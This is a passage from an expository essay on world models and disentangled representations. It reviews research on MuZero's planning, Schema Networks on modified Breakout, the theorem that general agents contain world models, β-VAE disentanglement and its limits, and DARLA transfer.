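MuZero's predictions were almost perfect over very short sequences of actions but grew steadily worse towards five or ten steps, the length it had trained on, even when the agent followed its usual policy. Jinke He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and the model was less accurate for the less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents discovered later. This limits planning, because search won't find a better strategy if the model wrongly rates it as poor.

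The team tested the model without the network's first guess at good moves by giving every action the same initial probability and estimating values by random play inside the model. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the first guess restored, planning improved on the guess in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. He and colleagues concluded that the first guess both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

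They speculate that MuZero succeeds mainly because its model gives the network a richer way to represent values, and much less because of planning. That seems too strong for Go, where the original MuZero kept improving when given far more search time than in training. But the experiments are good evidence that MuZero's model is accurate mostly for the sequences of actions it already tends to take.

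### How much the planning contributes

DeepMind researchers had already measured the contribution of planning by switching parts of it off. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They scored an untrained network as 0% and the full MuZero as 100%, and took the median across tasks:

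| Where the agent used deeper search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In the final test, search helped a lot only in Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go.

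A larger search in the final test could even lower scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below that of the standard agents, possibly because errors compounded. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator added only about two points. The team also tried breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of following the network's first guess. Scores collapsed even with the perfect simulator, because the value estimates were poor for positions that the agent would rarely choose to reach.

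The most relevant experiment for general intelligence used Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but agents using it still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. These results make it hard to explain how planning would produce generality, because search can't make up for a policy and values that don't carry over to a new maze, and if they do carry over, it is unclear what the model adds. However, each agent had learned only a single task, and the team suspected that many popular test games don't require much reasoning.

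### Breakout with a higher paddle

An earlier and better-known criticism concerned agents with no built-in model. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared A3C, a leading model-free method of the time, with a system developed at the AI company Vicarious. Vicarious trained A3C on its own version of Breakout and then changed the game slightly.

A Schema Network describes a game as a list of objects with yes-or-no attributes. It learns small rules, called schemas, such as "the paddle moves left if the player presses left and the space is free". Several schemas can predict the same event, so the network can represent different causes of it. To plan, it picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

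Neither system practised on the changed games. Their average scores were:

| Change to the game | A3C, images only | A3C, images and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard game, and raising the paddle or adding a wall changed its score little. In another test, the colour of a brick decided whether hitting it gained or lost a point. The team mixed the colours at random during training, then put all the bricks that gained a point on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side, while A3C showed no preference.

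The comparison between the Schema Network and A3C has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for standard Breakout, so the size of its drop is unknown. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what the original DQN used for each Atari game. It also coped better in Vicarious' version of Space Invaders, where raising the bunkers by 3% lowered its score only from 44.2 to 34.5, according to the company's *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017). The Schema Network was given the game's objects and didn't have to identify them itself, and the game had no randomness. A3C received similar information in one version of the test, but this helped it much less than the learned rules helped the Schema Network.

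The Breakout result supports Lake's complaint that a network can play a game well without understanding it flexibly, but not the claim that general-purpose training produces such understanding, because people designed the objects, the form of the rules and the planner. A3C had also trained on a single layout with a single goal, and nothing in its training rewarded knowledge that would carry over to other layouts or goals.

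### What later systems changed

Researchers have since worked on several of these problems. *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from 2024, describes how EfficientZero adds a term to MuZero's loss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

(*z*ₜ₊₁ − *M*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ))²

Here *z*ₜ₊₁ is the hidden state the network computes from the next real observation, and *M*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the hidden state the model predicted. The model therefore learns from every step, even when the reward doesn't change. Stochastic MuZero handles games with chance events, such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions. Gumbel MuZero improved the search and does well in Go with only two or four simulations per move.

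Dreamer learns to reconstruct images, so its model has more to learn from than MuZero's. According to He and colleagues, this might help a model generalise when data is scarce, and they warned against applying their results to agents trained with additional losses such as reconstruction. But when Hamrick's team also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, the model became only slightly more accurate and the agent behaved much as before. Dreamer 4's accuracy in regions of Minecraft for which it had no action labels is better evidence of progress.

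### Whether a general agent could do without a model

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. If he was right, the difficulties with learned models might not matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues tried to settle the question with a proof in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

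Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" loosely. In the theorem, it means a close approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which give the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal as an instruction. A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be told either to repair a machine by a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

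The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, it must satisfy a regret bound:

*P*(success of this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × *P*(success of the best possible agent)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also requires that the agent always make the same choice in the same circumstances, but it requires nothing else of the agent's training or internal design.

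### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent pairs of goals and watching which one it pursues. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and each push has a 0.3 chance of getting it through. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a choice:

- Beep first, then go to the door and push it ten times in all, getting through at most *k* times.
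- Flash a light first, then do the same, getting through more than *k* times.

The robot can't do both, so its first action reveals which goal it is pursuing. The number of successes in ten pushes follows the binomial distribution. For *k* = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of more than two is 0.62, so a perfect robot flashes its light. For *k* = 3, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so it beeps. Because the robot switches at *k* = 3, the observer estimates the probability as 3/10 = 0.3. This matches the true value only by luck, since a true value of 0.33 would lead to the same choices. More pushes would give a finer estimate. The robot never has to push the door during the questioning, because the observer needs only its first action.

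An imperfect robot can make the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.2, the robot would still have to make the same choices in this example, because the worse option falls too far short of the better one. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at *k* = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers the whole model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate *p̂* of a true probability *p* satisfies

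|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push involves two sub-goals and the opening signal adds one. For a perfect agent and *p* = 0.3, the bound is about 0.14 at that depth and about 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fail far more often than the best possible one, but it must still encode a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. At depth 10,001, its bound is 0.02.

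The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the estimate extracted from a perfect agent at depth 201 could still be off by about 0.003, three times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to help check that their plans are safe, but rare disasters would be the hardest thing to recover this way.

### Why a short-sighted agent escapes

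An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model in this sense. If it must choose between two levers, and its only goal is for a lamp to light immediately, it only needs to know which lever is more likely to light the lamp. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about any particular probability. In their proof, all actions have identical effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

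Longer goals differ because they require the agent to compare one chain of events with another. To decide whether three successes in ten pushes are likely, the agent must know more than that pushing is better than kicking.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the agents were built to learn a model from data and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that a model-free agent would acquire one.

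### Randomness and partial observation

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the paired goals by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though we can learn nothing from its choices.

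Cifuentes also found simpler questions that work for deterministic agents. The observer can ask the robot to choose between getting through the door on the next push and failing on each of the next *m* pushes. With *p* = 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, so a perfect robot prefers them to one success. Four failures have a probability of only 0.24, so it prefers the success. Together, these two answers place *p* between about 0.28 and 0.32. In general, the error with such questions shrinks roughly as log *n* / *n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

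The result for partial observation is weaker than it sounds. An agent might see the same thing in every state and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. It needs the probability only to choose its first action. After that, it can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, because the goals have no time limit, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

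Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study a more natural form of hidden information, in which nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical-looking junctions, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each building when it reaches the junction. This result proves only that the agent's memory distinguishes the buildings. To recover the local transition probabilities from that memory, the researchers have to assume that it can also predict the values of a range of other goals.

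### What the theorem adds to the argument

The theorem strongly supports part of the argument's first step, that general intelligence needs a world model. At least in simple environments, an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks unless its behaviour encodes how the environment works. Brooks could still be right that such an agent needs no explicit representation, but its designers can't avoid the problem of learning the world's dynamics.

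The theorem gives much less support to the second step, the claim that current training methods produce the ingredients, because it doesn't identify any existing system as a general agent of the required kind. MuZero and A3C each learn one goal per game, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the flaws in MuZero's model don't contradict it. Agents that follow instructions come closer to the required kind, but nobody knows the best possible success rate in the open world, so nobody can check whether these agents meet the regret bound.

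Real agents' world models are also more accurate in some places than in others. An agent may know exactly what happens when it submits a web form but be completely wrong about pages it never uses. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal can't keep a single failure rate over goals of every depth. Such an agent can't remember which sub-goals it has completed, so the result is less worrying for agents with a memory. They propose certifying the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time instead. Their test needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but can't be used to discover unknown facts about the world.

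As Richens and colleagues stress, the theorem also does not show that the agent stores a model in a recognisable form or uses one to plan. An agent could follow an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. An observer could work out the door's probability from the table, although no single entry describes the door. In the broad sense, the table contains a world model, because one can predict the results of actions from it, but the agent only looks up what to do. No real network could hold such a table for a large environment, which is a good reason to expect something more compact, though this argument isn't part of the proof.

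The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge. If two features of a state always change together, an agent can plan well in the usual environment without knowing which causes the other. The agent needs to know this once something changes one of them separately.

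## How a β-VAE separates the factors behind an image

An agent copes better with a change in one feature of its world if it represents that feature separately from the others. In 2017, a team at DeepMind reported that a neural network can learn to separate features in this way without labels identifying them. The team trained the network on pictures of simple shapes, and it learned to encode each picture as a handful of numbers. One number tracked the shape's horizontal position, another its vertical position and another its size.

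A representation is disentangled if each latent variable follows one underlying factor of the data. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) illustrated the benefit in *β-VAE* with a small green apple. If separate latents stand for shape, colour and size, a classifier that relies on the shape latent will recognise a big red apple just as easily. The researchers hoped this would help machines reuse old knowledge in new combinations, which Lake's group had described as a human strength. The result is early evidence that general-purpose training can produce concepts, though whether those concepts match real causes is a separate question.

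### Two networks and some noise

A β-VAE consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image *x* into a few latent variables, ten for the simple shapes. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from those latents alone. Training needs no labels, because the decoder's output is compared with the original image.

With nothing more than this, the system would be a plain autoencoder. It could mix position and size across its latents in any way that still let the decoder recover them. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds noise. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent, and the decoder receives

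*z* = μ + σε

where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small σ gives the decoder a precise reading. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the latent is pure noise and the decoder learns to ignore it.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

*L* = −log *p*(*x* | *z*) + β · Σⱼ *D*(*q*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ))

The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the noise. It is low when the decoder gives high probability to the real pixels. The second part adds up a penalty for each latent *j*. Here *q* is the bell curve that the encoder chose for this image, *p* is the standard normal distribution, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the same measure that DreamerV3 uses. For one latent it comes to

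½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and her co-authors raised β, usually to well above 1, and left the rest of the loss unchanged.

### What a latent costs

An unused latent, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, costs ½(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. Suppose instead that the encoder sets μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for some image. The penalty is then

½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 2.31 nats

If the encoder gives one latent a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 0.1, the KL divergence from a standard normal prior is about 2.308 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A β-VAE multiplies this divergence by β, so at β = 4 it adds 9.23 nats to the loss. This encoding lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than 9.23 nats. Reducing σ to 0.01, which makes the encoding ten times more precise, adds 2.30 nats to the divergence, or 9.19 to the loss at β = 4.

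A β-VAE's penalty grows as its latents become more precise, so training leaves a latent unused unless it improves the reconstructed image enough to outweigh the penalty. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes each latent as a noisy channel from the encoder to the decoder. The penalty, averaged over the images, is an upper limit on how much information the channels can carry.

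### Hearts, ovals and squares

The main test used a set of 737,280 small black-and-white images, later known as dSprites. Each image shows a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of six sizes and at one of 40 angles. The set contains every combination exactly once.

With β = 4, the network used one latent for horizontal position, one for vertical position and one for size. Two more encoded rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine of the angle. Their values repeated every quarter turn for the square, every half turn for the oval and every full turn for the heart, matching each shape's symmetry. None of the five latents encoded the type of shape. An ordinary VAE with the same architecture mixed at least two factors in nearly every latent.

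To put a number on this, the team devised a test:

1. Pick a factor, such as size.
2. Generate pairs of images that have the same size but differ at random in everything else.
3. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in every latent, and average over many pairs.
4. Give these averages to a simple linear classifier, which has to name the factor that the pairs shared.

If one latent varies only with size, its average difference will be close to zero whenever size is the shared factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor.

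| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| The true factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, which learns with some information about the factors | 99.3% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN, a rival method without labels | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE (β = 1) | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |

The 99.2% score is weaker evidence that the β-VAE separates the factors than it looks. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) showed a β-VAE that encoded position and size but not rotation, and still scored 100% on a version of the test without the shape factor. The classifier can identify rotation by elimination, because if the latents for position and size all differ, rotation must be the shared factor.

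Kim and Mnih proposed a stricter test. It rescales the latents to comparable ranges, finds the one that varies least among images with a shared factor, and measures how reliably that latent identifies the factor. The best setting of the β-VAE averaged about 0.73 out of 1 on the same shapes. The model could find position and size but was less successful with rotation and shape.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, offered another measure, the mutual information gap. For each of the *K* factors, it compares the latent that carries the most information about the factor with the runner-up:

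(1/*K*) Σₖ [*I*(best latent; *v*ₖ) − *I*(second-best latent; *v*ₖ)] / *H*(*v*ₖ)

*I* is the information that a latent carries about the factor *v*ₖ, and *H* is the most it could carry. For 32 equally likely positions, *H* is ln 32 = 3.47 nats. If one latent carries 3.0 nats about the position and the next carries 0.2, the gap is (3.0 − 0.2)/3.47 = 0.81. If two latents carry 2.5 and 2.4 nats, the gap is only 0.03, even though the network as a whole may encode the position very well.

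### Faces, chairs and the choice of β

The 2017 team also trained β-VAEs on pictures of chairs, computer-generated faces and photographs of celebrities. On chairs, single latents controlled the viewing angle, the width and the style of the legs. The decoder could draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training set. On the celebrity photographs, latents controlled the direction of the face, emotion, hair style and skin colour. One latent turned an elderly man into a younger woman, so it had merged age and gender, which people regard as separate.

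These results are harder to judge than the dSprites scores. Nobody has a complete list of the true factors behind a photograph, so the team varied one latent at a time and looked at how the picture changed. Kim and Mnih pointed out that such inspection is subjective and reveals little about how reliably a method works.

People also had to choose β, which was 4 for the shapes, 5 for the chairs, 20 for the generated faces and 250 for the celebrities. If β is too low, the network can mix the factors, and if it is too high, too little information gets through to keep them apart. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing it with the help of some labelled images, or by eye. The weights are therefore trained without supervision, but calling the whole procedure *unsupervised* is somewhat generous. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic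 Feedback* (2024) still describes the best value as practically intractable to find.

### Why the latents line up with factors

A penalty on information explains why the network uses few latents. It less clearly explains why one of those latents should vary with size alone, since the loss has no term for size.

Burgess and colleagues explained this separation using the information bottleneck, the idea of passing as much useful information as possible through a narrow channel. Because of the noise, the decoder often can't tell two nearby codes apart. These confusions harm the reconstruction least if nearby codes belong to similar pictures, so training favours latents along which the picture changes smoothly. The team tested this on pictures of a single blurry blob that differed only in the blob's position. A β-VAE used two latents for the two directions, while an ordinary VAE spread the same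 information over four, and a small change in one of those four could make the blob jump or appear twice.

Some factors also affect the reconstruction more than others. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong, while a small error in its angle makes only a few wrong. A network with a very tight bottleneck should therefore encode only position. As the bottleneck widens, extra precision about position helps less and less, until the network does better by encoding size as well.

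To check this order, Burgess's team gave a simplified model the true factors and let it adjust the noise added to each, under an information limit that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. The model kept only position below 5 nats and began to keep size at around 6. Its output images showed the right kind of shape by 15.4 nats and the right angle by 23.8. This supports the claim that some factors are more useful to the decoder than others. Because the model was given the factors, the experiment can't show that a network would discover them.

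This account does not yet explain why position and size end up in separate latents. Rotating the axes of the latent space by 45° would replace those two latents with two mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, and a decoder can easily undo it. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that the VAE loss in its ideal form has the same value before and after such a rotation, so the loss does not favour separate latents over mixed ones.

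They traced this to a simplification used in practice, where the encoder gives each latent its own σ and makes the noise in different latents independent (a diagonal covariance). The designers of VAEs probably chose it because it is easy to compute, but it also means the rotated and unrotated versions no longer score equally.

A small example shows how. Suppose that two latents *a* and *b* determine three pixels, with brightness 4*a* + *b*, −3*a* + *b* and 5*a* − *b*. The average squared error that the noise causes is then

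(4² + 3² + 5²)σ*ₐ*² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ*ᵦ*² = 50σ*ₐ*² + 3σ*ᵦ*²

For small σ, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through the product of the two σ's. With that product fixed at *P*, the error is lowest, at 24.5*P*, when *a* is precise and *b* is noisy. After a 45° rotation, each latent is a mixture of *a* and *b*, and the error becomes 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂². Its minimum is 52.4*P*, more than twice as high for the same penalty, because both latents now matter a good deal and neither can be left noisy without adding substantial error.

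Training therefore favours latents that change the picture by very different amounts and in unrelated ways. Principal component analysis (PCA), an old statistical method, finds something similar. It picks out the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Because a VAE's decoder is nonlinear, the resemblance holds only in the neighbourhood of each image.

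Rolínek and his co-authors tested the explanation by removing the shortcut. They built an otherwise standard β-VAE whose noise could be correlated between latents, and measured disentanglement with an adjusted version of the mutual information gap. On dSprites, the modified model scored 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. On an artificial dataset with a simple linear structure, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they changed only the suspected cause and disentanglement fell sharply.

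The explanation works only if factors differ in how strongly they affect the picture, but horizontal and vertical position affect it about equally. In Burgess's experiment, the two always received equal shares of the information. The PCA account doesn't clearly explain why, as Higgins's team found, the latents for position very often follow the horizontal and vertical axes instead of the diagonals.

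The β-VAE's way of separating factors is partly learned and partly built in. Nobody programmed position or size into it, but people did supply the assumption that a few independent variables lie behind the data, a bottleneck of the right width, and, unintentionally, a preference for a particular alignment. These assumptions are generic enough that the DeepMind group who argued against hand-built knowledge would presumably accept them. But the alignment depends on which features change the most pixels, and important features of the world are often small.

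### The cost in image quality

The main practical drawback of a high β is blurry pictures. Chen and colleagues explained it by splitting the average penalty into three terms:

*I*(*x*; *z*) + *D*(*q*(*z*) ‖ Πⱼ *q*(*z*ⱼ)) + Σⱼ *D*(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ))

Here *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and *I*(*x*; *z*) is the information the latents carry about the image. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the latents depend on one another and is zero if they are independent. The last term keeps each latent's overall distribution close to a standard normal. Raising β increases the penalty on all three terms, so a β-VAE discourages dependence between latents but also discards information the decoder needs to reconstruct the image.

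Two teams independently proposed putting the extra weight on the total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih's version, FactorVAE, takes a batch of codes and shuffles the values of each latent among the images. If the latents are independent, the shuffled codes look just like the real ones. An additional network learns to tell the shuffled codes from the real ones, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. At about the same reconstruction error on dSprites, FactorVAE averaged 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's test, compared with 0.73 for the β-VAE. Chen's version, β-TCVAE, estimates the total correlation directly from each batch, without an additional network. On images of chairs, it found two properties that the β-VAE had missed: the chair's material and, for swivel chairs, the rotation of the legs.

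Burgess's team took a different route, which was to widen the bottleneck during training. Their loss replaces the usual penalty with

γ · |*D* − *C*|

where *D* is the total divergence, γ is a large constant and the target *C* rises slowly from 0 to 25 nats. The network encodes the most valuable factors first and adds others as room becomes available. On a coloured version of dSprites, it separated position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals.

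Chen's team believed that the β-VAE works because it penalizes total correlation. In their models, lower total correlation did go with better separation. But Rolínek's β-VAE with correlated noise also penalizes total correlation, and it separated the factors badly, so the penalty can't be the whole reason. Latents can also have low total correlation without being useful, since latents that carry no information are perfectly independent.

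None of these methods is dependable. About half of the β-TCVAE runs could score poorly, although they differed from the good runs only in their random starting weights. When Chen's team made some combinations of viewing angles more common than others in a small experiment with computer-generated faces, good separation became less likely. Most real data are uneven in this way, unlike dSprites.

### An agent that learns to see first

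Separate latents are useful to an intelligent system only if they help it do something. In the Breakout experiments, agents that had learned directly from pixels did badly when small details of the game changed. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, tried to make agents less fragile by training their vision separately, in three stages:

1. A β-VAE learns from images of the environment, without rewards.
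2. The team freezes the encoder, and an agent learns a task by reinforcement learning with the latents as its input.
3. The agent faces a changed environment with no further training.

One task took place in a three-dimensional game with pink and green rooms. The agent gained a point for picking up a can or a balloon and lost one for picking up a hat or a cake. During the second stage, it met hats and cans only in green rooms, but in the final test they appeared in pink ones. An agent with tangled latents might learn something like "can in a green room" as a single feature, which would not help it in a pink room. If separate latents describe the object and the room, the agent can ignore the room.

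In the other task, a simulated robot arm had to reach for an object. The team then changed the camera angles and used object colours the agent had never seen. They also moved the agent from the simulation to a real arm, with real shadows and reflections.

Across the tasks and three learning algorithms, DARLA's median improvement in transfer was 2.7 times. In the most informative comparison, DARLA usually did better than an otherwise identical agent whose vision used a lower β. The other agent had seen the same images and kept more information about them, using all 32 latents, while DARLA used only 8 for the robot arm. Over many versions with different values of β, agents with better-separated latents tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.6).

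This is some of the best evidence that disentangled features matter for behaviour, but it has limits. The vision network had already seen every object in every room during the first stage, so only the policy faced a new combination in the game. The appearance of things was mostly what changed between training and test, while the goal and the rules stayed almost the same. When the team let the encoder keep learning during the second stage, transfer got much worse with the A3C algorithm but remained very good with DQN, and they had no explanation for the difference.

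DARLA also ran into the β-VAE's weakness with small details. At the value of β needed to separate the factors in the game, the objects disappeared from the reconstructions because they took up few pixels. An agent that has to collect cans needs to see them, but the original loss doesn't account for that. DARLA therefore compared images using the features of another trained network instead of comparing them pixel by pixel.

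### Single latents and single neurons

If separating factors is a natural way to represent the world, brains might do it too. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared β-VAEs with earlier recordings of 159 neurons in a brain area that responds to faces. The recordings came from two macaques as they looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The team trained the β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs.

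Many comparisons between networks and brains test whether all of a network's units together can predict neurons' activity. This one tested whether most of the prediction for a single neuron could come from a single latent. One neuron responded much as the latent for gender did, and another as the latent for smiling did. The β-VAEs scored higher on this one-to-one match than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, a large face-recognition network and a hand-built model of faces that had been the standard in the field. They scored as well as equally small groups of real neurons did when matched against the whole set of neurons. The match became much worse when the team replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of them, so it depended on how individual neurons respond.

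Across 400 β-VAEs, the better a network separated the factors, the more closely its latents matched single neurons, with a correlation of 0.96. The team also estimated the values of 12 latents from the activity of just 12 neurons, and the decoder used them to produce recognisable versions of faces that the network had not been trained on.

The match is striking but partial. The β-VAEs captured some of the dimensions of a face and missed many others. The hand-built model explained more of the neurons' activity overall when it used all its dimensions. The latents' meanings were also less clear to people than the examples suggest. When 300 people chose labels for the latents from 17 options, an average of 32% agreed on the most popular label, against 12% expected by chance. All the photographs were cropped greyscale images of faces from the front, with neutral or mild expressions.

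Higgins and colleagues concluded that separating factors is a plausible learning objective for the visual brain. That seems fair as a claim about plausibility only, since two systems can arrive at similar variables through different kinds of learning. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) later extended the approach to people. Human raters could make sense of most of the model's latents, and the latents predicted brain-scan responses to faces well.

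### The method in 2025 and 2026

β-VAEs belong mainly to the history of the argument by now, although work on them continues. The 2024 work on closed-loop disentanglement combines a β-VAE with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps, so that the bottleneck widens automatically instead of on a hand-made schedule. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) studies VAEs with a penalty on total correlation and runs experiments on simple three-dimensional shapes and handwritten digits. These are still small, tidy datasets of the kind that researchers used in 2018.

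The VAE's combination of reconstruction and a divergence penalty has spread further than the goal of one latent per factor. DreamerV3's world model has a loss of this type, but its training doesn't require a separate latent for each property of an object. Large language models don't have a small set of noisy latents, so if they contain separate concepts, these must have formed for different reasons than in a β-VAE trained on dSprites.

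## Whether the factors a network finds are causes

A β-VAE can give size its own latent variable without having learned that one could change size separately in the world. It is easy to confuse statistical independence, meaningfulness and causality. Two factors are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. A factor is meaningful if people recognise it and can name it. It is causal if someone could change it by itself, with predictable effects on what we observe.

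Body height and foot length are both meaningful, and we can imagine either one changing without the other, but they aren't independent, since tall people tend to have long feet. In dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the factors have all three properties. They are meaningful to people, they are independent because every combination appears exactly once, and the drawing program can set each one separately. So when a β-VAE does well on these images, we can't tell which of the three properties it has picked up.

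### A rotation that no image can rule out

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabeled images alone aren't enough for a network to find the true factors without assumptions about both the network and the data.

The simplest case has two factors, position *p* and size *s*, which are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. Turn the axes by 45° to get two new variables:

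*a* = (*p* − *s*)/√2

*b* = (*p* + *s*)/√2

Each new variable is a sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, and its variance is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The covariance of *a* and *b* is ½(1 − 1) = 0, which for jointly normal variables means they are independent. So *a* and *b* have the same joint distribution as *p* and *s*.

One decoder might draw perfect pictures from *p* and *s*. A second decoder can take *a* and *b*, recover *p* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *s* = (*b* − *a*)/√2, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. No number of images would provide evidence for one decoder over the other. Yet *a* mixes the two factors equally, since raising it by 1 moves the object by 0.71 and also shrinks it by 0.71.

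The trick also works for distributions that aren't normal. Suppose the two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a picture has the values 0.84 and 0.50. Stretching each factor into a standard normal gives 1.0 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, and converting them back to the original scale gives 0.76 and 0.76. The theorem's proof uses this construction. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, it yields infinitely many remixed sets in which every new factor depends on every old one.

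Statisticians had known a similar result since 1999, and Locatello and colleagues thought their theorem would not surprise people who study causality. Infinitely many models can produce the same observations, and any of them could be the true causal model.

### Twelve thousand models

To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets. They tried six penalty strengths for each method, with 50 random seeds for each strength. The seeds fix the starting weights and other random choices.

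On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

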